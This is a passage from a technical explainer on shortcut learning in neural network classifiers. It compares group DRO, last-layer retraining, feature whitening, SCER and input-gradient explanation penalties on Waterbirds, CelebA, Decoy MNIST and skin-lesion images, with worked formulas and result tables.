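Suppose all four groups start with a weight of 0.25 and η is 0.1. If the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2, it multiplies that group's weight by e<sup>0.2</sup>, or 1.22, and the weight becomes 0.29 after the third step. If the loss stayed at 2 in this group and at 0.1 in the others, the group would hold about 97% of the weight after 25 draws from each group. In practice, the group's loss should fall as the network trains on it, and another group may then have the highest loss.

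A simpler approach, importance weighting, uses fixed weights to make rare groups count as much as common ones. On Waterbirds this worked almost as well as group DRO, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% compared with 91.4%. But it failed on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Worst-group accuracy there was 64.8% with fixed weights, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO. Some groups are harder to fit than others, so equal weights do not produce equal losses. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex, the group DRO solution also minimizes the weighted loss for some set of fixed weights. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so such weights may not exist for them.

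### Why large networks needed regularisation

With standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. The loss was therefore close to zero throughout, so group DRO had no high-loss group to focus on. The errors appeared on new images, because a large network can memorise the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise other waterbirds on land.

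Sagawa and colleagues tried two forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. The first was a much stronger ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty, a term λ‖θ‖² in the loss that discourages large weights. They raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The second was early stopping, after one pass through the data instead of 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images.

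| Settings | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, group DRO did 17 points better than ordinary training on Waterbirds but no better on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless concluded that group DRO needs strong regularisation to outperform ordinary training.

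Regularisation alone made the shortcut problem worse. When a network cannot fit every example, ordinary training leaves errors in the small groups because they hardly affect the average. With early stopping on Waterbirds, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 7.1% even on the training images, compared with 74.2% for group DRO. Their average test accuracies were almost the same, at 93.8% and 93.2%.

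Even with the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with a gap of 1.0 point for the largest group. The researchers therefore added *C*/√*n*<sub>g</sub> to each group's loss before comparing the groups, where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the group's size and *C* is a constant. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so the network has to fit the small group more closely. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

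### Refitting only the last layer

Group DRO trains the whole network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that changing a small part of it can be enough. (Their paper lists the sizes of the four Waterbirds groups but assigns them to the wrong groups.)

Most of the layers in a ResNet-50 turn an image into a list of 2,048 numbers, called its features. For each class, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. If the network misclassifies a duck in a forest, its features might describe the duck poorly, or the features might be good but the last layer might give too much weight to the forest.

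To find out which, the researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against plain grey.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, land and water backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
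| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks could recognise the birds about equally well without the background. A network's score for a complete image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that one could reduce the background's influence without losing the information about the bird.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, discards the last layer and fits a new one on images evenly divided among the groups. For Waterbirds, they used about 500 images from the validation set, which developers normally set aside for choosing settings. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They fitted it ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy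 on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background no longer helps the new layer classify images in the large groups.

In another experiment, researchers trained the network only on the two large groups, which contain no birds on the wrong background. Its worst-group accuracy was 31.9%, and rose to 89.9% after they refitted the last layer on balanced training images. On Waterbirds, then, the low accuracy came mostly from how the last layer weighted the features, not from the features themselves.

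This does not show that networks always learn the core feature. Much of the network's ability to recognise birds came from ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds. When the researchers trained a network on Waterbirds from scratch, refitting the last layer raised its worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. When they fitted only a last layer to the ImageNet network, without first training it on Waterbirds, they got 88.7%. Pretraining mattered much less on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images. A network trained on CelebA from scratch reached 85.0% after refitting.

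Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a version of the images that Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias, which join a simple digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle determined the label. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a refitted last layer could recognise the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always agreed, the problem lay in the features as well as the last layer, since the features were about as useful for recognising vehicles as those of a network that had seen only digits, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 61.4%.

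Refitting also had a limited effect on how much networks rely on texture. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify an object by its texture, so they may call a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant. On images where shape and texture conflict, a standard ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

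### Whitening the features

Kirichenko and colleagues needed balanced images to fit the new layer. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to reduce the shortcut's influence without knowing what the shortcut is. A linear probe, like the new last layer in deep feature reweighting, is a linear classifier fitted to the features of a network whose weights stay fixed.

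Developers usually fit such a classifier with an ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty on its weights. Holstege and colleagues showed that this penalty favours features that vary a lot. Let λ<sub>j</sub> be the variance of the features in direction *j*, and let *v*<sub>j</sub> be how much the classifier's score changes when the features move one standard deviation in that direction. With τ as the strength of the penalty, the total is

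$$\tau \sum_{j} \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

If the background has a variance of 25 and the bird a variance of 1, the penalty for relying on the bird is 25 times as large as the penalty for relying on the background to the same degree. Whitening recombines and rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. The penalty is then the same for every direction.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. Accuracy was 23.6 points higher than with standardisation, which rescales each feature separately but leaves the correlations between them unchanged. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, probably because it helps only when the shortcut varies more than the core feature. In MultiNLI, the shortcut is words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. Holstege and colleagues suggest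 that these words may not be a simple feature, and that the model may also need them to judge the sentences correctly.

Combining whitening with deep feature reweighting further improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on the other two datasets.

### Changing the features during training

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, changed the features as well as the last layer. Their method, SCER, calculates the average features of each group during training. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water gives a direction associated with the background, and the difference between the averages for waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a direction associated with the bird. An extra loss pushes the classifier away from the first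 direction and towards the second, while the main loss still focuses on the worst group.

SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds. Park and colleagues compare this with 78.6% for group DRO, a figure from another study. However, Sagawa and colleagues had reported 91.4% for group DRO, and deep feature reweighting had reached 92.9%. Small differences mean little because the studies used different training settings, but SCER shows no clear advance on this dataset.

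SCER did better on a version of Coloured MNIST. When the correlation between colour and label in the training data was 80%, SCER scored 73.6% and group DRO scored 73.1%. At a correlation of 99%, SCER scored 56.0%, while group DRO fell to 38.7%.

Image-text models such as CLIP can classify Waterbirds images without training on the dataset, so they don't learn the 95% correlation between bird type and background from it. But they may have learned similar associations from the web, and their low scores on the SpuriVerse benchmark suggest that spurious correlations remain a problem for them.

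### How much the developers must know

Group DRO and SCER require a group label for every training image, so somebody has to identify the shortcut and label it. The labels do not have to be perfect. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Group DRO trained with the resulting 64 groups still reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original groups, compared with 86.7% when trained with the original groups and 37.8% for ordinary training.

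Other methods try to infer the groups. Many train one network to find training examples that are hard to classify, then train a second with more weight on those examples. If the first network classified Waterbirds images by background alone, it would be wrong on exactly the 240 training images in the two small groups. But if it memorised the training data, it would make no errors from which to infer the groups.

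Kirichenko and colleagues compared several of these methods on Waterbirds. Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast search the training data for the small groups. Spread Spurious Attribute learns from a small labelled set, then estimates which group each remaining image belongs to.

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 98.1% |
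| Just Train Twice | Validation set, to choose settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | Validation set, to choose settings | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation set, to train and choose settings | 89.0% | 92.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation set, to train and choose settings | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Every method that beat ordinary training used group labels somewhere. The validation set also made the task easier than usual, because Sagawa and colleagues had split each type of bird equally between land and water. If they had kept the training mix, its roughly 1,200 images would have included about 14 waterbirds on land. A single extra error would change the measured accuracy in that group by 7 points, so it would be hard to tell which settings were best.

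Park and colleagues also tested SCER without group labels on Coloured MNIST, using an earlier method to infer the environments. The inferred environments agreed with the real groups more than 95% of the time, which shows that a method can sometimes find the groups without labels, as long as the data contain examples from them. SCER's average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 68.2% for group DRO with the same inferred environments. The standard deviations were 5.5 and 7.0 points, so this is weak evidence that SCER was better.

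### When every training example fits the shortcut

Suppose every waterbird in the training set were on water and every landbird on land. A rule that uses the bird and a rule that uses the background would give the same answer for every image. If they were equally confident, they would also have the same loss on every image, so for any choice of weights *w*<sub>i</sub>,

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f_{\text{bird}}(x_i), y_i) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell(f_{\text{background}}(x_i), y_i)$$

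If every waterbird in the training images were on water and every landbird on land, no reweighting could favour a rule based on the bird over one based on the background. Group DRO would have only two groups, and the two rules would do equally well on both. A method that looks for the first network's errors would find none that distinguish the rules. SCER could not compare waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water, and deep feature reweighting would have no balanced images for training the new layer.

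Whitening needs no group labels, but it has the same problem. Holstege and colleagues analysed artificial data with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. From their formulas, we can calculate how much more a classifier relies on the core feature than on the spurious one after whitening, once both are on the same scale:

$$\frac{\text{reliance on core}}{\text{reliance on spurious}} = \frac{1 + \sigma^2 - \rho^2}{\rho\,\sigma^2}$$

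Here σ is the amount of noise in each feature, and ρ is the correlation between the spurious attribute and the label. With σ = 0.1, the classifier relies on the core feature 46 times as much as on the spurious one when the spurious attribute matches the label in 90% of training examples, and 5 times as much when it matches in 99%. The ratio approaches 1 as the share of matching examples approaches 100%, where nothing in the data distinguishes the core feature from the spurious one.

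Park and colleagues tested a similar case by leaving one of the four combinations of label and colour out of the Coloured MNIST training data. Worst-group accuracy was 9.7% for ordinary training, 16.3% for resampling the groups, 44.1% for group DRO and 59.6% for SCER. Label and colour were still not perfectly correlated, because another combination that went against the correlation made up 10% of the images. SCER could use those images to estimate the effect of colour.

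A few counterexamples can make a large difference. Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% by refitting the last layer, though they had only 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Researchers can easily make more such images by pasting birds onto other backgrounds. They could not do the same for the early COVID-19 datasets, where the source of an X-ray revealed the diagnosis.

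People can still provide information that the labels lack. Someone looking at a duck on a lake can mark the lake as irrelevant, even if every duck in the dataset is on a lake. With an explanation penalty, a rule that relies on the lake has a higher loss than one that relies on the duck, even though both classify every training image correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues suggested using such annotations to guide the last layer, but left this to future work.

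## Digits with a grey square in the corner and the first penalty on explanations

Ross and colleagues proposed such a penalty in 2017 and tested it on handwritten digits with an added shortcut. Their dataset, Decoy MNIST, puts a 4 × 4 pixel grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each 28 × 28 pixel MNIST image. In the training images, the brightness of the square is 255 − 25*y*, where *y* is the digit and 255 is white, so a 0 has a white square and a 9 has a dark grey one. In the test images, the brightness is random.

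On ordinary MNIST, their network with two small hidden layers classified 98% of the training images and 96% of the test images correctly. On Decoy MNIST, it classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. A network that used only the square would have scored about 10% on the test images, so this one had also learned something about the shapes of the digits. Ross and colleagues attributed this to the square not being a very simple feature to use and the digits not being very complex. To use the square, a network has to distinguish ten shades in four possible places.

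The square matches the label in every training image, unlike the colours in Coloured MNIST, so there are no counterexamples to give more weight to. There is also no second environment to compare with.

### What the labels leave out

In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) retells a story about a father teaching his son what a sports car is. They stand on a motorway bridge, and the father calls out whenever a sports car passes. After ten minutes the son says he understands. Then he points to an old red Beetle, because all the sports cars he has seen were red.

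The boy's rule fits everything his father told him. People teaching each other usually resolve this kind of ambiguity by explaining, but a supervised model receives only inputs and labels. Developers can narrow down the possible rules in other ways, such as collecting more data, choosing a network design that suits the task or discouraging large weights. None of these would reliably help with Decoy MNIST. More images made the same way would also have matching squares, and a general preference for small weights or simple rules could just as well favour the square.

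A rule based on the square and one based on the digit can have the same loss on every training image, as with background and bird when waterbirds only appear on water. A person who knows that the squares are irrelevant can supply the missing information. Explanation-based regularisation adds this knowledge to training as an extra loss on the model's attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input affected the output.

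The argument assumes that somebody knows which features are irrelevant and that the attributions faithfully describe how the model makes its predictions. If the attributions are not faithful, training may change them and leave the shortcut in place.

### From highlighted phrases to input gradients

Asking people for reasons as well as labels is older than the penalty. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, worked with film reviews that a program had to classify as positive or negative. In 1,800 reviews, one of the researchers highlighted "rationales", the phrases that best supported each label, marking about eight or nine per review.

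Their classifier was a support vector machine, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. For each rationale, they made a copy of the review with that phrase deleted. A good classifier should be less sure about the copy, because some of the evidence is missing. If *x* is the original review, *v* the copy, *w* the weights, and *y* is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, they asked for

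$$y\,(w \cdot x - w \cdot v) \ge \mu$$

where μ is the size of the gap they wanted. The classifier could violate this condition, but at a cost.

With 1,600 training reviews, the rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of the reviews had rationales, accuracy was 91.7%, so half of the rationales provided most of the benefit. In a separate timing study, three of four annotators took roughly twice as long when they highlighted phrases as well as choosing a label, and the fourth took more than four times as long.

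Zaidan and colleagues wanted to learn from fewer examples, not to handle distribution shift, and their test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews. Their annotators also marked what was relevant, whereas Ross and colleagues' masks mark what is irrelevant. The two kinds of marking are not simply opposites, because the text Zaidan's annotators left unmarked was clearly still useful. An ordinary classifier trained on the marked phrases alone did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed.

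They also saw why their method would be hard to apply to images. Suppose an annotator highlights the point where the lines of an 8 cross, because the crossing distinguishes an 8 from a 0. Making those pixels black or white would remove the evidence, but it would also add new features to the image.

Ross and colleagues avoided this problem by using the **input gradient**, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. This method doesn't require deciding what an image without the feature should look like. Input gradients are also quick to compute, which matters because a penalty needs new explanations throughout training. LIME, a popular explanation method, alters parts of an input many times and fits a simple model to the results. On Decoy MNIST, a LIME explanation took 1.54 seconds on a laptop, while an input gradient took 0.000045 seconds. At those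 speeds, explaining all 60,000 training images once would take almost 26 hours with LIME and less than three seconds with input gradients.

The technique for training on input gradients dates from the early 1990s. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun added the squared size of the gradient of the loss to the loss itself:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \right\|^2$$

This penalty discourages a network from reacting strongly to small changes anywhere in the input. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) credits them with first showing that it helps networks generalise.

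Reducing the penalty during training requires computing how the input gradient changes with each weight, which is a derivative of a derivative. Drucker and Le Cun called their procedure double backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation runs an input forward through the network to get the loss, then works backwards through the layers to calculate derivatives. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) describes the double version as joining the forward and backward passes into one network of twice the depth and running backpropagation through it. This takes more computation than ordinary training, so *Scaleable input gradient regularization* replaces it with an approximation that needs only two ordinary backward passes.

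### The loss, term by term

Ross and colleagues restricted the penalty to the features that people had marked. Their mask *A* has an entry for every feature *d* of every example *n*, which is 1 if the feature is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The full loss is

$$L = C + \lambda_1 E + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|^2$$

where

$$C = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}, \qquad E = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2$$

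The first term, *C*, is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Here *p*<sub>nk</sub> is the probability the model gives class *k* for example *n*, and *y*<sub>nk</sub> is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The term is small when the model gives the correct classes high probabilities.

The second term contains the explanation penalty, *E*. It adds up the log probabilities of all the classes, measures how this sum responds to each feature, and squares the result wherever the mask is 1. Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked better than probabilities. Summing over the classes was slightly more stable than using only the predicted class, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at the decision boundary.

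The last term is weight decay, an ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty on the network's weights θ. In most experiments, λ<sub>1</sub> was 1,000 and λ<sub>2</sub> was 0.0001.

If the mask is 0 everywhere, the second term disappears, leaving ordinary training. If it is 1 everywhere, the model must respond weakly to its entire input, much as in Drucker and Le Cun's method. Each example has its own mask, which is useful when a shortcut changes position between examples, as the square does. Examples without a mask still count towards the other two terms.

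The target gradient for an irrelevant feature is always zero, but nobody knows in advance how large the gradient for a relevant feature should be at each point. Even a model that uses a relevant feature correctly doesn't have a large gradient everywhere. Suppose the model's probability is *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−4x</sup>), where *x* is a relevant feature. The gradient of *p* is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 at *x* = 0, where *p* is 0.5, but only 0.07 at *x* = 1, where *p* is 0.98. A loss that penalised small gradients on relevant features would therefore penalise the model for being confident and correct.

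Ross and colleagues gave two reasons for penalizing explanations instead of using the masks to erase the squares. Masks can be imprecise even when people draw them, and a penalty still lets the model use the marked features if the evidence for them is strong. Erasing the squares can also cause a problem at test time. If the corners were black in every training image, the weights attached to those pixels would stay close to their random starting values, apart from the effect of weight decay, because the model would learn nothing about them from the examples. Squares in the test images could then disturb the predictions.

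### Two models with the same training loss

A model with two features shows how the penalty distinguishes between rules that fit the training labels equally well. Let the logit be *z* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, and let *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) be the probability of the positive class. The core feature is *x*<sub>1</sub>. The other feature, *x*<sub>2</sub>, is a shortcut that always equals *x*<sub>1</sub> in the training data, and the mask marks it as irrelevant.

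For a positive training example at (1, 1), models with weights (1, 3) and (4, 0) both have a logit of 4. Each gives the correct class a probability of 98.2%, so each has a cross-entropy of −ln 0.982, or 0.018.

To calculate the explanation penalty, we need the derivative of the summed log-probabilities with respect to the second feature:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = \big[(1-p) - p\big]\,w_2 = (1-2p)\,w_2$$

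The penalty before multiplication by λ<sub>1</sub> is the square of this quantity, (1 − 2*p*)² × *w*<sub>2</sub>². It is 0.964² × 3², or about 8.4, for the model with weights (1, 3) and zero for the model with weights (4, 0).

| Weights | Cross-entropy at (1, 1) | Explanation penalty | Sum of squared weights | Probability of the positive class at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.018 | 8.4 | 10 | 12% |
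| (4, 0) | 0.018 | 0 | 16 | 98% |

In the last column, the shortcut reverses. The correct class at (1, −1) is still positive because the core feature has not changed. The model that relies on the shortcut has a logit of 1 − 3 = −2 and gets the example wrong, while the other model's logit is still 4.

Weight decay alone would lead to the wrong model here, because spreading the weight over two features that always agree gives a smaller sum of squares. With λ<sub>2</sub> = 0.0001, this lowers the weight decay penalty by 0.0006, and any λ<sub>1</sub> above about 0.00007 is enough to outweigh that difference.

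The factor (1 − 2*p*) also has a drawback, because it makes the penalty zero wherever *p* = 0.5. At (3, −1), the model with weights (1, 3) has a logit of zero, so its penalty there is zero, although it depends on the shortcut as much as before. With ten classes, the penalty is zero when a network gives every digit a probability of 10%. A network can therefore avoid the penalty by giving all classes equal probability on every example. The cross-entropy normally prevents this, but only if λ<sub>1</sub> is not too large.

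### Results on the digits and on a mixed table

When Ross and colleagues masked the squares in all the training images, accuracy on the Decoy MNIST test images rose from 55% to the level the same network had reached on ordinary digits. They knew where they had placed each square, so the masks required no manual work.

They also built a small table called Iris-Cancer. Each of its 100 rows combines the measurements of a flower, from a well-known iris dataset, with those of a breast tumour. The flower's species and the tumour's diagnosis both match the label, so a model can use either. The network classified 92% of test rows correctly, averaged over 350 random splits. When the researchers removed the four flower measurements from the test rows, accuracy fell to 81%. A network trained with those four features masked had almost exactly the same accuracy with and without them.

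Iris-Cancer is a weaker demonstration, because the same four columns were irrelevant in every row and a developer could have deleted them. But it also provided a check on the attributions, because the drop to 81% shows that the ordinary network relied on the flower measurements. The network's input gradients were large for those measurements, but in the example the researchers showed, LIME picked out only one important feature, a tumour measurement.

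In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) repeated the Decoy MNIST experiment using a different network with a single, wider hidden layer. The table gives the average accuracy over groups and the accuracy on the worst group. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, the groups were the ten digits.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
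|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 63.9% | 22.4% |
| Penalty from 2017 | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| Their strongest method | 97.0% | 94.7% |

The 2017 penalty removed most of the failure. The same network could reach 97.0%, so the penalty fell almost five points short on average accuracy and nine points short on the worst group. The full recovery that Ross and colleagues reported may therefore depend on the network and its settings.

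### A flat gradient at the training points

An input gradient describes a model's behaviour only very near one input. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) states the objection that a model can therefore satisfy a gradient penalty at the training points and behave differently everywhere else.

Suppose a masked feature *x* is always 0 or 1 in the training data, and a model adds 4(3*x*² − 2*x*³) to its logit. The gradient of this expression is 24*x*(1 − *x*), which is zero at both 0 and 1, so the explanation penalty is zero for every training example. Yet the model still uses the shortcut, because the expression rises from 0 to 4 between the two values, enough to change a probability from 50% to 98%.

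The same trick would work on Decoy MNIST, since its training squares have only ten shades. A network's output could stay flat around each of those shades and change only between them.

How often training finds such solutions is an open question. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* reports that stochastic gradient descent did not find them in its experiments, which penalised the gradient over whole inputs rather than a masked part. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) did find one when they used a mask, in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*. They trained a small network on points with two coordinates and penalised the gradient with respect to the second, vertical coordinate. Near every training point, the boundary between the classes was almost vertical, so moving a point slightly up or down did not change the prediction. Between the points the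 boundary curved, so larger moves could change it.

Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. It makes a network's output smoother, so we can infer more about nearby points from a zero gradient at one point. Heo and colleagues also proved that in Gaussian processes, a type of model that is easier to analyse, the penalty removes an irrelevant feature's influence only if the model's functions are very smooth. But weight decay acts on all the weights in a neural network, so it also makes core features harder to learn.

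This makes it harder to say how much of the improvement on Decoy MNIST came from the masks. When Ghitu and colleagues reduced the share of training images with masks but kept weight decay at its usual setting, accuracy barely changed for any method that used weight decay. When they reduced weight decay as well, the 2017 penalty quickly got worse, so weight decay had apparently been making up for missing masks. Their own method is designed to keep the gradient small throughout a region around each training image, and the version that did best in the table used no weight decay in this second experiment.

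### How many masks, and how accurate

Ross and colleagues studied the number of masks with another artificial dataset of 5×5-pixel images in four colours. In one class, the four corners have the same colour and the three pixels in the top middle all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule is enough to classify every image, but the network learned the corner rule each time they trained it.

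When the researchers masked the corners, the network switched to the other rule. This took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the training data. With fewer masks or a smaller λ<sub>1</sub>, the network often used a mixture of both rules. But 50 masks were enough if the researchers included masked examples in every training batch. With 50 masks among about 20,000 images, around half of their 256-example batches would contain no masked image if sampled at random, and the penalty would have no effect on those steps.

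Another test suggests a similar number for digits. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) used a version of Decoy MNIST with a square in each corner. Its network reached 98.7% accuracy on ordinary digits and 72.5% with the squares. After further training with feedback on 189 images, about 0.4% of the training data, it came within 1.7 points of its original accuracy.

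Masks can also reduce the number of labelled examples a network needs, which was Zaidan and colleagues' original aim. On the small coloured images, a network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples when a mask covered everything except the corners, but needed almost 10,000 without masks. Masking an easy feature can make a task harder, even if the feature is a shortcut. When the mask covered only the corners, the network did worse than with no mask until it had enough examples to learn the other rule.

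The harm from an inaccurate mask depends on the type of error. Ghitu and colleagues tested their own method with masks they had deliberately enlarged, shrunk, shifted slightly or moved somewhere else entirely. Enlarging did the most harm because the mask then covered part of the core feature. Shrinking had little effect. They concluded that people who draw masks should aim for accuracy rather than quantity.

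Even an accurate mask covers only the shortcuts somebody has noticed. Ghitu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that relied less on one shortcut relied more on others. They argue that this is mainly a problem of finding the shortcuts and drawing the masks, but a model can still rely more on a shortcut its developer has missed.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Developers normally choose λ<sub>1</sub> using validation data, but this fails if those data contain the same shortcut. In a validation set taken from the Decoy MNIST training images, the squares would still match the digits, so a network that used the squares could score higher than one that ignored them. The best setting might then appear to be no penalty.

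Ross and colleagues suggested increasing λ<sub>1</sub> until the cross-entropy and the explanation penalty are about the same size, a rule that needs no unbiased data. In their tests, accuracy under the changed conditions was highest at this point. Setting λ<sub>1</sub> wrong by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger λ<sub>1</sub>, the cross-entropy no longer mattered and the network did no better than guessing.

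The rule comes from experiments where the researchers could check the answer against test images with random squares, and it may not hold for other networks and datasets. Heo and colleagues did not face the same difficulty in a later comparison on a harder version of the digits, because they chose their settings on validation images where the decoy no longer matched the label. Developers who have such images can also use them to check whether a model relies on the shortcut, but many will only have data that contain the shortcut.

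### Searching for other rules without masks

Sometimes nobody knows what the shortcut is. For these cases, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called find-another-explanation, which uses the model's own attributions as masks:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. For each training example, mask the features with the largest input gradients. The researchers usually took all those with at least 67% of the largest value, which was about 2% to 5% of the features.
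3. Train a new network with the explanation penalty on those masks.
4. Add the new network's most important features to the masks and repeat, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

This procedure pushes each new network away from the rules that earlier ones used, producing a series of networks that may be similarly accurate on the training data but rely on different features. An expert can then inspect them and choose among them. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of a network also behaved differently despite similar test accuracy, but those differences arose only by chance.

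On the small coloured images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top middle. There was no third rule to find, so the third network guessed at random and its explanations were noisy. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the flower measurements. Later ones had lower training accuracy but did better on test rows without those measurements. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition recovered the accuracy the network had on ordinary digits, without anyone marking a square.

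These successes depended partly on the first network using the shortcut. If it had used the core feature, the procedure would have penalised that feature and pushed the second network towards the shortcut. On Decoy MNIST, the networks in the last round similarly began to use the squares again for some images. By then, the masks probably also covered many of the digits' strokes.

The training data can't show which network in the series is best, but Ross and colleagues could tell because they had test data without the shortcut. Without such data, an expert has to judge from the explanations, and input gradients for individual pixels can be hard to interpret. A grey square in a corner is easy to recognise as irrelevant, but irrelevant words in a text may be harder to spot. The researchers also applied the procedure to messages from two online discussion groups, one about atheism and one about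 Christianity. The most important words changed from one network to the next and mostly seemed reasonable each time. Training accuracy stayed high in most rounds, while test accuracy was unstable.

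## Skin lesions with coloured patches

Ross and colleagues drew the grey squares in Decoy MNIST, so they knew where to put the masks. Photographs of skin lesions contain a similar shortcut that nobody added for an experiment. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. They used 21,654 photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), whose archive combines images from many research groups. About half of the 19,372 benign images show a brightly coloured patch on the skin next to the lesion, but none of the 2,282 malignant images do.

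*Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces the patches to a study of moles in children, in which researchers placed the patches next to healthy lesions. A patch therefore shows which study an image came from, much as the metal markers in chest X-rays showed which hospital an X-ray came from.

### Two ways a patch can mislead a model

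Rieger and colleagues weighted the training loss so that benign and malignant images counted equally overall. Half of the benign weight then belongs to images with patches, so among the images without patches, cancers carry twice as much weight as benign lesions. A network that recognises patches can lower its loss by classifying every lesion with a patch as benign and doubling the odds of cancer for every lesion without one. If a lesion without a patch had even odds of cancer based on its appearance alone, the network would then put the probability at 67%.

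The doubled odds would cause false alarms. The other rule would cause a missed cancer whenever a malignant lesion had a patch beside it. Missed cancers are worse, but an ordinary test cannot reveal them because the archive contains no images of malignant lesions with patches.

Researchers have to make these test images by editing existing ones. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* describes one test that inserts patches into images of malignant lesions and another that replaces the patches in benign images with artificial skin. As a control, the researchers also painted over random parts of images without patches. This sometimes greatly lowered the predicted probability of cancer, so a change in prediction after an edit doesn't always mean the model relies on the patch. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and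 Measuring Property Gradients* similarly blends patches from five other images into each melanoma image.

### Finding the patches automatically

To avoid outlining thousands of patches by hand, Rieger and colleagues first ran SLIC, a standard algorithm that divides an image into segments of similar colour. A patch usually formed its own segment. They then calculated each segment's average colour and marked the segments that differed substantially from typical Caucasian skin. Some patches stood out by their hue and others by their saturation or brightness, so the researchers applied the filter repeatedly.

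The rule works only because the patches look different from the surrounding skin. On darker skin, the same filter could mark the skin itself as irrelevant.

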